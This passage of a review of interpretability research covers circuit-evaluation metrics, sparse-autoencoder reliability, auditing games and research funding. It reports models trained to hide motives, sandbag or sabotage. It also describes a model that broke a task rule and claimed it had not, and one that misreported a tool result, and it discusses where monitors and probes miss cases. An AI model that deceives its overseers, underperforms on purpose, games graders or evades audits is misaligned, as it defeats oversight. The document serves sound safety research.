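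Real circuits show the same effect. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored Wang's 26-head circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with replacement values learned to preserve the model's outputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found lower scores with resampling than with mean ablation, and showed that scores also depend on whether researchers ablate whole components or single connections. Different choices might have led researchers to a different circuit, and therefore to a different account of how the model does the task.

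A high average can also hide where a circuit fails. Zhang and colleagues compared individual answers, allowing only the two names in each prompt as possible answers. With mean ablation, Wang's circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct name. The circuit therefore explains the model's successes much better than its failures, which are usually what safety researchers want to understand. On this task, the gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that were equally close to a tie. Near-ties, where models tend to make errors and a small disturbance can change the answer, therefore don't fully explain the gap.

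They then looked for what was missing and added 63 combinations of a head and a text position. This raised the share of the model's errors that were reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The model made only 225 errors on the new prompts, so the exact share is uncertain, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. This is good evidence that researchers can show that a mechanistic claim is deficient, and sometimes repair it.

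### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Another problem with claims about features is that the list of features depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

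Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features had clear, accurate explanations, so a single training run misses features that another would find.

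Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strength overlapped more than Top-k SAEs. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with this kind of penalty on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly reassuring explanation. Features that reappear across random seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface details of the text. Groups of unstable features can also describe the same low-dimensional space in different ways, just as different pairs of axes can be drawn on the same sheet of paper. A researcher may therefore be able to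 reproduce a claim about the whole space even if the individual features differ. But Barez and colleagues note that rare features are among the least stable, and an auditor may be looking for behaviour that a model rarely shows.

The underlying question is identifiability, meaning whether training a dictionary recovers the model's true features, apart from their order and scale. Mathematicians have proved that older forms of dictionary learning do this if the feature directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think large overlaps between directions are probably unavoidable in language models. Some researchers now fine-tune the model together with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) and force the dictionary's directions apart, which makes the decomposition unique. This gives them a verified account of the altered model, but they still have to show that it applies to the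 original.

### Good scores for random networks

Researchers often judge a feature by whether a language model can write an explanation of it and then use that explanation to identify which highlighted words in new texts activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, yet in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially at larger sizes.

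Scores on the test fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random network can preserve enough of the structure of language for an SAE to find explainable patterns. Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words at every depth, while features in later layers of trained models were less tied to particular words. So trained models have more abstract features, but the usual score doesn't measure abstractness.

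In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, Top-k, recovered 43%. In an easier setting with equally common features, Top-k recovered 99.9%, so the method can work when its assumptions hold.

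The researchers also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma and Llama models, but fixed some of the weights at their random starting values or limited how far they could move from them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making precise edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. The mildest restriction still let each dictionary direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so it could learn something useful. Even so, a score that barely differs between the two kinds of SAE can't show that the normal ones have found the model's own features.

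### How a successful patch can mislead

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction within an activation to show that it carries a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records which of two people is giving a drink, but later components use only the second, which is zero on all normal inputs. The activations for the two people are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

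A researcher now takes the second activation and patches only the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, from the first. The result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Because the second number has changed from 0 to 1, later components react, and the model's answer may change just as the researcher predicted. The diagonal direction therefore appears to store the giver's identity, although the model normally uses neither number for this. The researcher can detect the mistake by copying the whole activation, which gives (1, 0), leaves the second number at 0, and has no effect on the answer.

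Several explanations of a model can also pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help. In one of its examples, two equally simple explanations are mirror images of each other, so no rule that treats mirror images alike can choose between them.

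Some of this variety may be harmless. A network with two redundant pathways contains two sufficient circuits, and a good explanation would include both. The problem is more serious when two different algorithms fit the same activations, because a claim about which one the model runs may then be untestable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses requiring only that an explanation predict or control behaviour. This standard suits the pragmatists better than researchers who want to recover the program itself.

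In larger models, an explanation may also depend on the prompts used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a common automated method produces markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Checking the tests on known mechanisms

Researchers who know how a model works can check whether their tests favour the right explanation. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly artificial models built to carry out specified computations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these models and four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and measured how often the faithfulness score favoured the one that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new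 prompts.

Researchers altered known circuits by exchanging some of their parts. On a task about completing a span of years, the worse of two altered circuits scored better in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. When they compared the known mechanism in one InterpBench model with altered versions of it, the worse circuit scored better in 71.7% of comparisons with zero ablation. The better-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit.

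They then tested circuits from four automated search methods. On the pretrained models with resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. These mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of 1 or 2 percentage points in agreement. The errors with zero ablation on altered circuits are more worrying, because much worse circuits often got the better score.

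Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can score well because it still works with these unusual inputs, even if it is a poorer account of what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuit. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher.

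Their measure of "better" also uses resampling, so it isn't fully independent of the problem. The known mechanisms in InterpBench agreed with their models on 97 to 100% of answers by this measure, which suggests the measure works well there. It is less convincing for one of the pretrained models, where the published circuit agreed on only 34%.

### Proposals for a common standard

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. MIB tests whether methods can find circuits and the variables a model uses in its computation. SAEBench combines reconstruction scores with practical tests, such as removing gender bias. AxBench tests steering, and RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept. But Korznikov's partly random SAEs did well on tests taken from SAEBench and RAVEL, so a benchmark score means little until researchers know how well a partly random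 method would score.

Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect |
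| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost when they are ablated |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

Barez and colleagues ask researchers to define the behaviour and choose baselines before applying a method, and to report all five dimensions along with the failures. For causal tests, they also ask researchers to ablate random sets of components of the same size. Following these steps would catch many of the problems above, but it is expensive. Barez and colleagues also accept that their thresholds are partly arbitrary and that their formulas aren't the only reasonable ones. Their sufficiency score, for example, divides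 the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. In the earlier example with mean ablation, this gives 2.8/4.0, or 0.7, while the usual faithfulness formula gives 0.6.

Others want the field to adopt ordinary statistical practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, calls for uncertainty estimates and comparisons with null models. It applies the same standard to pragmatists, because a method can appear useful on a task by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a single unstable estimate could give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

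*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to attach confidence intervals to the results of patching and ablation. Suppose a circuit agrees with the model on 85 of 100 randomly chosen prompts. A simple 95% interval (the Hoeffding bound) runs from about 71% to 99%, so another circuit that agrees on 80 might be just as good. Asiaee's intervals remain valid even if researchers watch the results come in and stop early, or concentrate on inputs where they suspect a failure. A version that adapts to how much the results vary made certification 10 to 30 times more efficient in the paper's experiments.

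In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, much as R² does in ordinary regression, and correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, about seven will look important by chance even if none is. These statistics can show that a result is more than noise, but several incompatible circuits could all pass the same tests.

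*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can check each other's work. It starts from the dispute, described earlier, over how small networks learn group operations, in which the first two explanations had both passed peer review. The platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages. Reviewers could revise their judgements at any time, and practices that proved useful would become guidelines. An audit would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. One precedent is biology's minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

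Some replication work is already under way. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open replications of interpretability and safety studies. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an automated checker that reruns interpretability studies carried out by AI agents. In one study, the agent had written that its results strongly supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. In another, ablating the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. These examples show that simple checks can catch serious errors in agents' work, but they are little evidence of how common such errors are in research by people.

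### What would settle the matter

Researchers can already refute mechanistic explanations, as the work on Wang's circuit shows. They don't yet have a test that reliably distinguishes a correct explanation from a wrong one that produces the same answers. Shared tasks and better review would help them look for one, but they also need to try any proposed test on cases where the correct explanation is already known.

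A blind trial could test a standard for verifying explanations. One group would train realistic language models with known mechanisms and mix in random networks. Other teams would propose explanations without seeing the answers, and say in advance which experimental results would prove those explanations wrong. The organisers would add false explanations designed to reproduce the same behaviour. Judges would then apply the standard without knowing which explanations were true.

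The standard would pass if it accepted nearly all the true explanations, rejected nearly all the false ones, and gave the same verdicts when the judges changed the seed, the type of ablation or the wording of the prompts. The organisers would have to set the acceptable error rates beforehand. Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones, so independent teams would also need to test accepted explanations of ordinary models on new inputs, including ones the models get wrong. If incompatible explanations kept passing, researchers could still use them to make predictions but would have no grounds for saying that any one of them described how the model worked.

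## Whether looking inside finds what behavioural tests miss

A correct explanation of a model may not reveal anything that ordinary testing would miss. The case for funding mechanistic research on safety grounds depends on whether it finds problems that black-box methods miss, or finds them sooner or at lower cost. To measure this, researchers need models with known flaws, and investigators who look for those flaws with and without access to the models' internals. They usually set this up as an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw that someone deliberately trained into a model.

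### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a game around a model trained to secretly pursue high ratings from its reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators won if they found the objective behind the model's odd behaviour.

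*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams won. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer. The teams also used methods other than testing the model and looking inside it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the model's training data.

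Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were the most useful aids. But the sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that it was just a complicated way of searching those documents.

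The researchers therefore repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text, including a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the published game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to any training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the habit described there as a known bias of reward models.

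This is the clearest controlled evidence that looking inside can find something that conversation misses, but it comes with several qualifications:

- The researchers read activations just before the model's midpoint, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.
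- When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.
- The NLA helped agents find the common motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they discovered.
- Another Claude model graded the reports. Two of the researchers had calibrated it on 22 reports that they graded by hand.

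A 13% success rate may still be useful because agents are easy to run again. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. At 3% per run, it would be about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among up to nine wrong ones.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single model can't show how well a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

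The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and the table shows its results when it had one more tool.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
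| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The agent can also have the model write the user's next message, or force it to begin its answer with particular words. These methods get around the model's learned tendency to hide things when it answers as an assistant, but an ordinary chat window wouldn't offer them. They worked best on models that had learned from documents.

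White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse than agents without them.

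SAEs clearly helped in one case. The agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But two of the black-box tools raised this to 15 of 16. None of the white-box tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having that model generate user messages exposed the behaviour, because it repeatedly made up users who worked at Anthropic.

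These results depend on the agent as well as its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made the agent's results worse because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter SAE output heavily to make it usable, and they expect that more work on all the tools would improve performance.

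### Models that underperform on purpose

Black-box methods have more trouble with sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK's AI Security Institute with five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were benign. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the investigators. Including benign models allows the game to test for false alarms, which AuditBench can't do because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

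In the first phase, a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, the team could also train the models and classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

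The blue team relied too heavily on black-box evidence, which often made the harmless quirks look suspicious. The deception probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But the quirks also set them off, and the team had difficulty judging how far to trust them, so it couldn't use them to reach a reliable verdict.

The most effective method in the game was training each suspected model on a single correct answer from the test. Both sandbaggers then showed their full ability. Some benign models also improved, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging, but a developer who only wants an accurate measure of ability doesn't need to know the cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for now. They also warn that real sandbaggers might not respond as readily, and that one blue team and ten models (including those from a practice game) are too few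 to estimate error rates.

Behavioural auditing can work well when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly. The automated reports and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others. In this test, adding a human reviewer was enough to catch the other two, without looking at activations. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to hide from audits, and they name concealment and evaluation awareness as the next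 things to test.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

SAEs also compete with a much simpler white-box method, a probe trained directly on a model's activations. If an SAE finds the features the model actually uses, a detector built from those features should work better than such a probe when data is scarce or the text is unfamiliar.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on a large set of datasets, under difficult conditions chosen because SAE features might have an advantage there. The advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared against stronger baselines. SAE features performed poorly when the data changed and failed to represent complex concepts. SAE detectors did perform best on some individual datasets, so the researchers also tested whether adding them to ordinary methods helped. They could not design a combination that consistently beat a combination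 of ordinary methods alone. SAEs did reveal misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same in the test of harmful intent mentioned earlier. The simple baseline that beat the SAEs was a linear probe, which also needed little compute.

A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* thinks it was unfair to use the same layer for every task, since a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another. Another reply in the discussion is that the probing results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unexpected features. But AuditBench tested SAEs for discovery and found little overall benefit.

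Hendrycks and Hiscott treated the harmful-intent result as evidence against mechanistic research in general. It is better evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because the probe that outperformed them also reads the model's activations. The relevant comparison for deciding whether to look inside a model is between a probe and a good black-box monitor.

### A million interactions and 100 bad ones

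Researchers often report a probe's recall, the share of bad cases it catches. A developer who monitors a model in use also needs to know how many alarms the probe will raise. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions. Out of a million interactions, 100 are bad. The probe then produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 catches

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,100 alarms is genuine. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need around 840 hours to check them all. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

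A second check can cut the alarms to a manageable number. If developers pass all the alarms to a slower method that keeps 90% of the genuine cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 genuine cases and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to read them all. This works only if the slower method doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. In the sandbagging game, for example, a second check would have helped little if the same harmless quirk had set off both methods.

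False alarms are less of a problem in an audit of a single model before release, where investigators can use an alarm to decide where to look next. A probe that is too noisy to monitor a million conversations could still be useful in such an audit.

### Whether two methods miss the same cases

Suppose a black-box monitor misses 20% of bad cases and a probe misses 30%. The probe is worse, but a developer may still want both. If their errors are independent, together they miss

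0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

or 6%. If the probe also misses every case that the monitor misses, they still miss 20%, and the probe has contributed nothing. In the best case the two never miss the same case, and together they catch everything.

The probe's overall recall is 70% in all three situations. To tell them apart, researchers have to count how many of the 20 cases in every 100 missed by the monitor are caught by the probe. The probe catches 14 of them if its errors are independent of the monitor's, and none if it detects only cases the monitor already caught. Adding the probe can also increase false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions, the two together can flag up to 2%, or 20,000 in a million.

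It is risky to assume that behavioural tests and interpretability methods fail independently, because a case that is hard for one may be hard for the other. In AuditBench, the strongest training against confessing made models harder to audit with nearly every tool. But a monitor reads text while a probe reads activations, so the probe can detect a suspicion that the monitor misses because the model didn't write it down.

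### What internal evidence has changed on real models

Anthropic's audits of its own models contain the best evidence of this kind. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, changed the result of a safety assessment, which measuring suspicion without intervening can't do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure Claude Opus 4.6's unexpressed suspicion that it was being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. One evaluation checked whether the model does damage while writing code, such as deleting important files. By this measure, the model was suspicious in 16% of those transcripts, although it never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for real conversations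 on Claude.ai. It was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model voiced no suspicion, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed it.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. They use the percentages to compare tests, since a different number of tokens would have given different figures. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant sentence. Here, too, using both methods would have caught more than either alone.

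In several other cases, behavioural testing had already found the problem and internal evidence helped to explain it:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had decided early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers went looking for a cause and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.
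- Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged tool had returned 492, and didn't mention the conflict. This could have been deliberate deception. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.
- Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the task, which made an innocent mistake less likely. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

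The faulty training data is the most convincing of these, because the researchers could find the data and read it. The evidence about Mythos Preview's intentions depends more on trusting the NLA. In a toy version of the problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a hint in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. This supports the NLA's account, but the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

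Anthropic's investigations of its models' cybersecurity incidents also mostly explain behaviour that people already know about. Knowing the cause could help a developer choose a remedy, but it isn't evidence that white-box methods would have caught the attack beforehand.

In all these cases Anthropic checked its own work, though often with a second method. Outside researchers can test NLAs on open models, using trained versions and code that Anthropic has released, but they can't repeat an audit of Opus 4.6 without its activations. Newer studies of NLAs also give reasons for caution. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true accounts of activations with false ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It won only 56 to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one or more false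 claims, where chance is 50%. So an NLA description may clearly match its activation but still contain a crucial error.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and catch a silent fabrication. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results and reduced the number of false claims by drawing on several layers and positions, among other changes. They found that long training could make some auditing results worse, so a better score for reconstructing activations doesn't guarantee a better auditing tool. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

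### Why planted flaws may give the wrong answer

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted in models. They have to do this to know what a test should find, but it can make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations. A flaw that developed gradually over ordinary training may be more spread out.

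The invented documents also helped the investigators. The model with the hidden motive had been trained on a study that described its biases, so it had words for what it was doing, and some NLA descriptions named the study. A naturally occurring flaw might have no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that models can't put some of their information into words. An NLA might miss that information, though another white-box method could still detect it.

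Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A real model that planned to underperform might write down its plan, which would make it easier to catch, but it might also adapt to the investigators' methods, which would make it harder to catch.

The training method makes a large difference to how often agents succeed. Across all tools in AuditBench, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose flaw was not planted deliberately. Investigators in these games also usually know that there is something to find, whereas a real auditor may face a model with no serious flaw and has to decide when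 to stop looking.

### A test on naturally occurring flaws

A better experiment would use flaws that nobody planted. Developers keep old versions of their models and later learn that some had problems, such as switching languages or misreporting what a tool returned. They could give these versions, along with repaired versions as controls, to auditors who don't know about the problems. The organisers would randomly assign the auditors to two groups. One would use only black-box methods, and the other would also have access to activations and weights. Both groups would get the same budget, so the black-box group could run extra tests with the share that the other group spent on training and running its tools.

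The main result would be the white-box group's success rate on flaws that the black-box group missed. Measuring it takes a lot of flaws. If black-box auditors miss 20%, the organisers need about 150 flaws to get 30 misses. If the white-box group found ten of those 30, a 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 17% to 53%. If it found none, the rate would probably be below 10%. A single developer may not have 150 suitable flaws, so several companies would have to contribute, or the organisers could add planted flaws and report them separately.

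Old flaws are a biased sample because people found most of them by noticing odd behaviour, so the organisers would also need to run the comparison on new models before release. Both groups would submit sealed reports, and an outside referee would try to reproduce each flaw. The referee would then follow the model for a year to see which problems both groups had missed. This would take longer and produce fewer cases, but it could reveal flaws that only the white-box group had found.

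## How research priorities are set

Nobody is in charge of interpretability research as a whole. Its priorities come from many separate decisions, so no one can simply order an experiment like the one on naturally occurring flaws.

Research leads at AI companies choose what their teams work on and can change direction quickly, as Nanda and Lindsey did. Programme officers at foundations and government agencies write calls for proposals, which affect even people who never win a grant, because applicants adapt their ideas to fit the call. In training programmes such as MATS, mentors choose the participants and usually suggest or approve their projects. Conference reviewers judge work only once it is finished, but academics who need publications try to anticipate what reviewers will accept. Reviewers probably have less influence here than in many sciences, because much of the field's work appears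 without peer review.

Researchers also write agenda papers, which list the problems they think deserve attention. Funders and students looking for a topic may use these lists, though the papers themselves don't provide money or jobs.

### From a review of open problems to a call for proposals

One such list comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 authors, including Nanda and Lindsey, from about 18 organisations. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, paid for the review and gave feedback along the way. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, managed the project and combined the contributors' views. The review states that it doesn't necessarily reflect the opinion of any one author. It doesn't rank the problems, so readers can't tell which ones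 most of the authors would tackle first.

The problems fall into three groups:

- Methods: researchers need better ways to divide a network into meaningful parts, describe what each part does and check the description. The review says current ways of dividing networks lack solid theoretical foundations.
- Applications: researchers want to monitor and control models, predict what they will do in new situations, improve how they are trained, and learn science from them. For example, one team extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.
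- Socio-technical problems: the field has to work out how its findings could support laws and safety policies, and what should count as success. A company might use interpretability to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, which include evaluating certain models and reporting incidents.

In spring 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a much narrower pilot programme on methods to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models' reasoning to eliminate it.

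| Problem in the 2025 review | Place in the 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Dividing networks into meaningful parts | Only with a clear application to deceptive behaviour |
| Monitoring models for unsafe reasoning | Wanted, for deceptive behaviour |
| Controlling what models do | Wanted, as steering towards truthfulness |
| Predicting how models generalise | Out of scope on its own |
| Learning science from models | Out of scope on its own |
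| Effects on society | Only if the study analyses models' reasoning |

The call doesn't cite the review as an influence. It is broader than the table suggests, because it counts flattery, overconfidence and leaving out relevant information as deceptive if the model knows they are misleading. Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call on trustworthy AI for some of the excluded topics. Its agenda for that programme, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, drew on advice from experts in universities, industry and non-profits.

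The review and the call differ on what a method has to achieve. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability tools with the alternatives, but say a tool need only do about as well, since more research could put it ahead. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform methods without access to the weights. That requirement makes the funder less likely to pay for an elaborate tool that does worse than a simple one, as white-box tools often did in AuditBench. But it also puts ambitious work at a disadvantage, because such work may take years to show practical results.

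Universities help spread a funder's priorities. *Open call* (2026), a notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz, told science faculty about the Schmidt Sciences programme two months before the deadline and repeated its three directions: detection, steering and their applications. Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers then judged proposals on six criteria, including fit with the research agenda, though the call did not require proposals to match a listed topic word for word.

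Schmidt Sciences is also using a competition to find out what works. Its *AI Interpretability* describes red teams that produce deceptive behaviour and blue teams that have to detect it without knowing in advance what it will be. Under the rules in Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the competition tests how much access to weights and activations adds to black-box tools. Blue teams can check their detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 labelled lies and honest answers, but the red teams keep their new datasets private until the competition ends. The results could give programme officers better evidence for their next call for proposals than applicants' own predictions of success.

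### Where experts rank interpretability

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and divided the research into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate these areas. Many of the researchers were first author on a paper the team had chosen as an example of an area. Only 53 of those invited rated at least one area.

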